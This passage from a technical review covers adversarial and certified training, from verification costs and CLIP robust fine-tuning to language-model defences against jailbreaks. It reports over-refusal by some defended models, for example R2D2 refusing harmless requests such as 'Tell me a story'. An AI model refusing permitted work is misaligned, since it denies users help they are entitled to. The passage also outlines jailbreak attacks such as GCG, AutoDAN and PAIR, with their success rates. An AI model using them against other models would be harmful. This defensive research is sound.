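Certified training need not take longer per update than multi-step adversarial training. If T is the cost of an ordinary weight update and M is the number of attack steps, Melis and colleagues give these costs per batch:

| Training | Cost per batch |
|---|---|
| PGD | (M + 1)T |
| IBP | 2T |
| SABR, MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T |
| AD-CERT | (M + 2)T, plus one forward pass through the teacher |

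AD-CERT uses only one attack step on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so an update takes a little over 3T, compared with 11T for 10-step PGD. But it trains for 240 epochs, which by this count take more than twice as much computation as 30 epochs of 10-step PGD. It also needs a teacher, which must be trained first.

De Palma and colleagues' timings are consistent with this count. On the same graphics card, an epoch of N-FGSM with Exp-IBP or MTL-IBP took slightly less time than an epoch of 5-step PGD, and 10-step PGD took almost twice as long as 5-step PGD. Adding ForwAbs to N-FGSM increased its time only a little.

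Verification can take much longer than training. The table shows AD-CERT's times on part of an A100 graphics card.

| Dataset and ε | Training | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.3 hours | 13 minutes |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.1 hours | 15 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7.4 hours | 73 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4.4 hours | 10 hours |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25 hours | 43 hours |

To save time, the verification program first removes images that the network misclassifies or that AutoAttack can make it misclassify. It tries IBP on the rest, then slower, more precise methods, and uses branch and bound only on images still undecided. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, verification averages 26 seconds per test image. Training at this radius puts a weight of only 0.01 on the IBP bound, which leaves more work for the verifier than the weight of 0.5 used at 8/255.

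Kaulen and colleagues reduced the verification time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 on CIFAR-10, and the final Pareto fronts stayed the same. At 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208 for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 for SABR. They recommend that researchers focus on networks that are quick to verify instead of using longer time limits to certify a few more images.

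### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to one input, one network and one norm, for perturbations up to a given ε. Unlike an AutoAttack result, it rules out success by any attack within that limit, including future ones.

A max-norm certificate gives little protection under other norms. At 8/255, it is guaranteed to cover Euclidean perturbations only up to a length of 0.031, about a sixteenth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Rotations and sideways shifts can also fall outside the certified range.

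A new photograph needs its own check, even if the network has high certified accuracy on test images. Changing the network's weights invalidates the existing certificates.

For a new photograph with no label, a verifier can prove that the network's answer is stable but not that it is correct, so a certified answer can be wrong. An answer that is correct for the original image may also be wrong for some of the altered versions. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, some perturbations at 8/255 made a CIFAR-10 image show a different animal, and a certificate for such an image would guarantee that the network still gave the original label.

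## 2023 to 2026: multi-step training of vision-language and language models

Adversarial training multiplies the compute needed for a training run, which is already enormous for large pretrained models. Researchers therefore usually take a pretrained model and train it adversarially for a short time, which is called adversarial fine-tuning. For image encoders, the training loop is essentially the one that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Language models need a different attack because a word can't be changed by a small amount, whereas a pixel value can be changed by 1/255.

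### CLIP and TeCoA

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder that turn images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images so that each image and its caption have similar embeddings. To classify a photograph, a program embeds a phrase such as "A photo of a cat" for each class and picks the class whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no further training for new classes.

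Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed TeCoA, which fine-tunes the image encoder on adversarial images. If sₖ(z) is the cosine similarity between a perturbed image z and the phrase for class k, the loss is

−ln( exp(s_y(z)) / sum over k of exp(sₖ(z)) ).

The loss is cross-entropy, using the similarities to the class phrases as class scores. The original version used 2 PGD steps at ε = 1/255 and trained on ImageNet for 10 epochs. Mao and colleagues report an average robustness gain of more than 31 percentage points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

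### FARE

TeCoA makes CLIP less accurate on datasets other than ImageNet. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons. The loss uses only the ImageNet class names, so training can distort how the encoder represents everything else. The loss also relies on cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding, so the length can drift during training. This drift harms other models that use the full embedding.

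Their method, FARE, uses neither labels nor the text encoder. It trains the new encoder φ to give a perturbed image the embedding that the original encoder φ₀ gave the clean one:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂².

A small loss also preserves zero-shot classification. For any text embedding t,

|cos(φ(x), t) − cos(φ₀(x), t)| ≤ 2‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖₂ / ‖φ₀(x)‖₂.

For example, if the original embedding has length 10 and training moves it by 0.5, no cosine similarity can change by more than 0.1.

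Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE and their own version of TeCoA on ImageNet for two epochs, using 10 PGD steps of 1/255. They estimate that this took about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training. They do not write out the attack's update, but PGD with a max-norm limit normally follows the sign of the gradient.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy over 13 other datasets. The tests used two of AutoAttack's attacks, with 100 steps each, on 1,000 images per dataset.

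| Encoder | Training ε | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

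TeCoA does better on ImageNet, whose labels it used in training. On the other datasets, FARE keeps about 7 points more clean accuracy at each training ε. FARE's 0.5-point lead in robust accuracy in the last column comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images. The FARE encoder does no better than guessing on PCAM, scoring about 50% with or without an attack. Without PCAM, both methods have about 31% robust accuracy.

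Losses on some datasets were also much larger than the average. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE at ε = 4/255.

### Models built on CLIP

LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images, uses CLIP's image encoder unchanged. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced it with their own encoders without retraining the rest of the model. On VQAv2, a question-answering benchmark, accuracy with the original encoder was 74.5% on clean images and 0.0% on adversarial images at ε = 4/255. With the FARE encoder trained at ε = 4/255, accuracy was 68.3% and 30.5%, respectively.

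They also tested attacks that try to make LLaVA output a sentence of the attacker's choice. These succeeded in all 150 trials with the original encoder and in none with either encoder trained at 4/255. At ε = 2/255, attacks on the original encoder succeeded every time with 10,000 attack steps but only 59.3% of the time with 500.

Altered images can also make a model comply with harmful requests. With the original encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests without an attack and 24 under an attack at ε = 16/255. With FARE, it complied with 13 and 15, respectively. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary, because stronger attacks may follow.

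### Training steps and later methods for CLIP

The best available evidence on step count for CLIP is a comparison of two TeCoA encoders of the same size, both trained at ε = 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced 2 steps and 10 epochs with 10 steps and 2 epochs, keeping the total number of attack steps the same. On ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 54.6% to 70.3%, and robust accuracy at 1/255 rose from 35.8% to 53.2%. On the other datasets, average clean accuracy rose from 50.3% to 53.1%, but robust accuracy stayed at 38.2%. The improvement may not come from the longer attack, because the number of epochs and other training settings also changed.

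Later methods are mostly designed to preserve more of what CLIP learned in its original training. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on a classification dataset is itself a problem because it differs so much from that original training. Its method, AdvFLYP, uses images and captions from the web instead. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets a limit on how far an image's embedding may drift, based on how the original text encoder responds near that image.

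Short attacks are still used in training. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) trains with 3 PGD steps on images and texts at several levels of abstraction, and reports a mean robustness gain of 6.4% over FARE. That figure comes from 20-step PGD, a weaker test than the one Schlarmann and colleagues used.

### Why text needs a different attack

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can replace or add tokens but cannot change one slightly. Finding the worst addition requires searching over possible token sequences, whose number grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens.

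It is also harder to decide which changes to text should count as adversarial, because a single new word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a small change to a pixel leaves a picture's meaning intact. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which adversarially fine-tunes CLIP's text encoder, excludes attacks on whole tokens for this reason.

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2, the first adversarial training method to make language models robust to several kinds of attack. It trains the model on harmful requests with text appended by a search algorithm called GCG. At every step, GCG uses gradients to find possible replacement tokens, then runs the model on hundreds of candidates, which makes training very slow.

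### Continuous attacks on token embeddings

A language model converts each token into an embedding before processing it, and embeddings can change by any amount. CAT, the method Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) present in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, therefore attacks the embeddings and leaves the text unchanged. Each training example has a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ and a safe answer y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that."

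1. Add a perturbation δᵢ to the embedding of each token i in the request.
2. Take 10 steps that make the harmful answer more likely: δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log f(ŷ | x + δ)), where f is the probability that the model gives an answer.
3. Keep the Euclidean length of each δᵢ at or below ε.
4. Update the weights to make the safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely under the perturbation, while also training on ordinary conversations.

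The update uses the sign of the gradient, as IFGSM does, but limits the perturbation's Euclidean length. Xhonneux and colleagues set this limit, ε, relative to the average size of the model's embeddings, at 0.05 to 0.075 for the three largest models. For the two smaller ones, the paper gives both 0.1 and 0.3.

The loss in step 4 has three parts:

−0.5 · log f(y | x + δ) + 0.5 · log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(y′ | x′),

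where x′ and y′ are a harmless request and its answer. Harmless examples outnumber harmful ones by seven to one. In early experiments, models that pushed the second part too far stopped answering harmless requests. The first two parts therefore have cut-offs, beyond which further improvement barely counts.

A second method, CAPO, needs no harmless data. It compares the trained model f with the original model f₀:

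h = log[f(y | x + δ) / f₀(y | x)] − log[f(ŷ | x + δ) / f₀(ŷ | x)],

and minimises (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. Pushing h beyond 2 raises the loss, which discourages the model from moving too far from the original.

### The saving over discrete attacks

R2D2 needs 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes to generate one adversarial example. CAT and CAPO need 10 of each, or about 128 times fewer passes in total. Over all of training, Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2 uses 299 times as many passes as CAPO, and based on their counts it uses about 700 times as many as CAT. These ratios are larger partly because R2D2 processes more adversarial examples, about 64,000 compared with about 23,000 for CAPO.

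The measured times agree with the count. On one A100 graphics card, a weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT or CAPO. R2D2's batches were four times as large, so it took about 120 times as long per example.

### Robustness and over-refusal

Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 40 harmful requests, using attacks that change the text. AutoDAN evolves a prompt by repeated selection, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request. The table shows each attack's success rate, the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered, and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

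| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% | 60.3% |
| Zephyr with R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 61.7% |
| Zephyr-7B with CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% | 56.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 54.3% |
| Mistral-7B with CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% | 50.7% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% | 69.4% |
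| Phi-3-Mini with CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% | 67.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 67.2% |

Training on perturbed embeddings clearly made models more robust to attacks on text, even though those attacks fall outside the perturbations used in training. GCG, for instance, adds tokens, whereas CAT only moves the embeddings of existing ones. The improvement was uneven, and PAIR still succeeded on most requests to Mistral-7B. For Zephyr with R2D2, the paper's text gives a PAIR success rate of 40%, but its table gives 60%. A single request changes a success rate by 2.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

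The paper describes Phi-3-Mini with CAPO as fully robust to every attack tried, but its appendix reports a 17.5% success rate for an attack that puts 64 examples of compliant answers before the request.

The models lost some ability as they became more robust. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, Zephyr-7B fell from 7.28 to 5.51 with CAT, and Phi-3-Mini fell from 8.14 to 7.53 with CAPO. The standard version of MMLU can miss over-refusal because it omits the chat format normally used for users' messages. When Xhonneux and colleagues restored that format, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, Zephyr-7B with CAT refused 217, and the original Zephyr-7B refused none.

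Some of R2D2's refusals depended on phrasing. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse requests phrased as commands.

### One step against ten in language models

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma, the smallest of their models, using CAPO with one attack step instead of ten. One-step training reduced GCG's success rate from 70% to 7.5%, while ten-step training reduced it to 17.5%. The one-step model lost 2.5 points on MMLU, compared with 1.4 for the ten-step model. Training without any attack lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, so the gain in robustness depended on the perturbations.

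This result is encouraging for training with less compute, but it covers only one small model and one attack on 40 requests. It does not rule out catastrophic overfitting, which a multi-step attack on the embeddings would reveal most directly. Such attacks could also speed up testing. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under continuous attacks and under GCG, although the reported p-value corresponds to a sample of only four models.

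*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) tests a defence that uses a different kind of step, making K gradient updates to a language model's internal activations at inference. Across three models, raising K from 2 to 64 steadily lowered the attack success rate but increased refusals of harmless requests. Robustness improved more slowly beyond about 16 to 32 steps, and the default is 20.

### Mixing continuous and discrete attacks

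Continuous attacks do not cover every change an attacker can make to text, so *MixAT* (2025) combines them with discrete attacks during training. It reports that the resulting models are significantly more robust than those trained with earlier methods that used only one kind of attack, and that the approach scales to large models. Xhonneux and colleagues had lacked the computing power to try models with 70 billion parameters.

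Adversarial training is also limited by the requests it uses, because a stronger search around the same few requests does not add new ones. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) uses a generative model to better represent the range of requests a language model may receive. Like the use of generated images for CIFAR-10, this improves the training data instead of adding attack steps.

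### Certified training at this scale

No one appears to have applied certified training to CLIP or large language models yet. The closest work is on image classifiers. *LipNeXt* (2026) trains networks with more than a billion parameters on ImageNet and reports certified results 8% better than earlier work at ε = 1 and 3% better at ε = 36/255. It leaves training on pairs of images and text to future work.

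Like SortNet, LipNeXt limits by design how much its output can change, but it measures change by Euclidean length. If the list of class scores never moves further than the input does, a perturbation of length ε can reduce the gap between two scores by at most √2 · ε, so the prediction cannot change if the top score leads every other by more than that. The guaranteed radius is small by the max-norm standard used for CLIP. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a guarantee up to a Euclidean length of 1 covers max-norm changes only up to about 0.66/255.

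More data helps these networks too. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the field, cites a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the training set added about 5% certified accuracy. At that rate, each further 5% gain requires doubling the data again.

Even a proof that a language model is robust to every small perturbation of a request's embeddings would not cover text added to the request.
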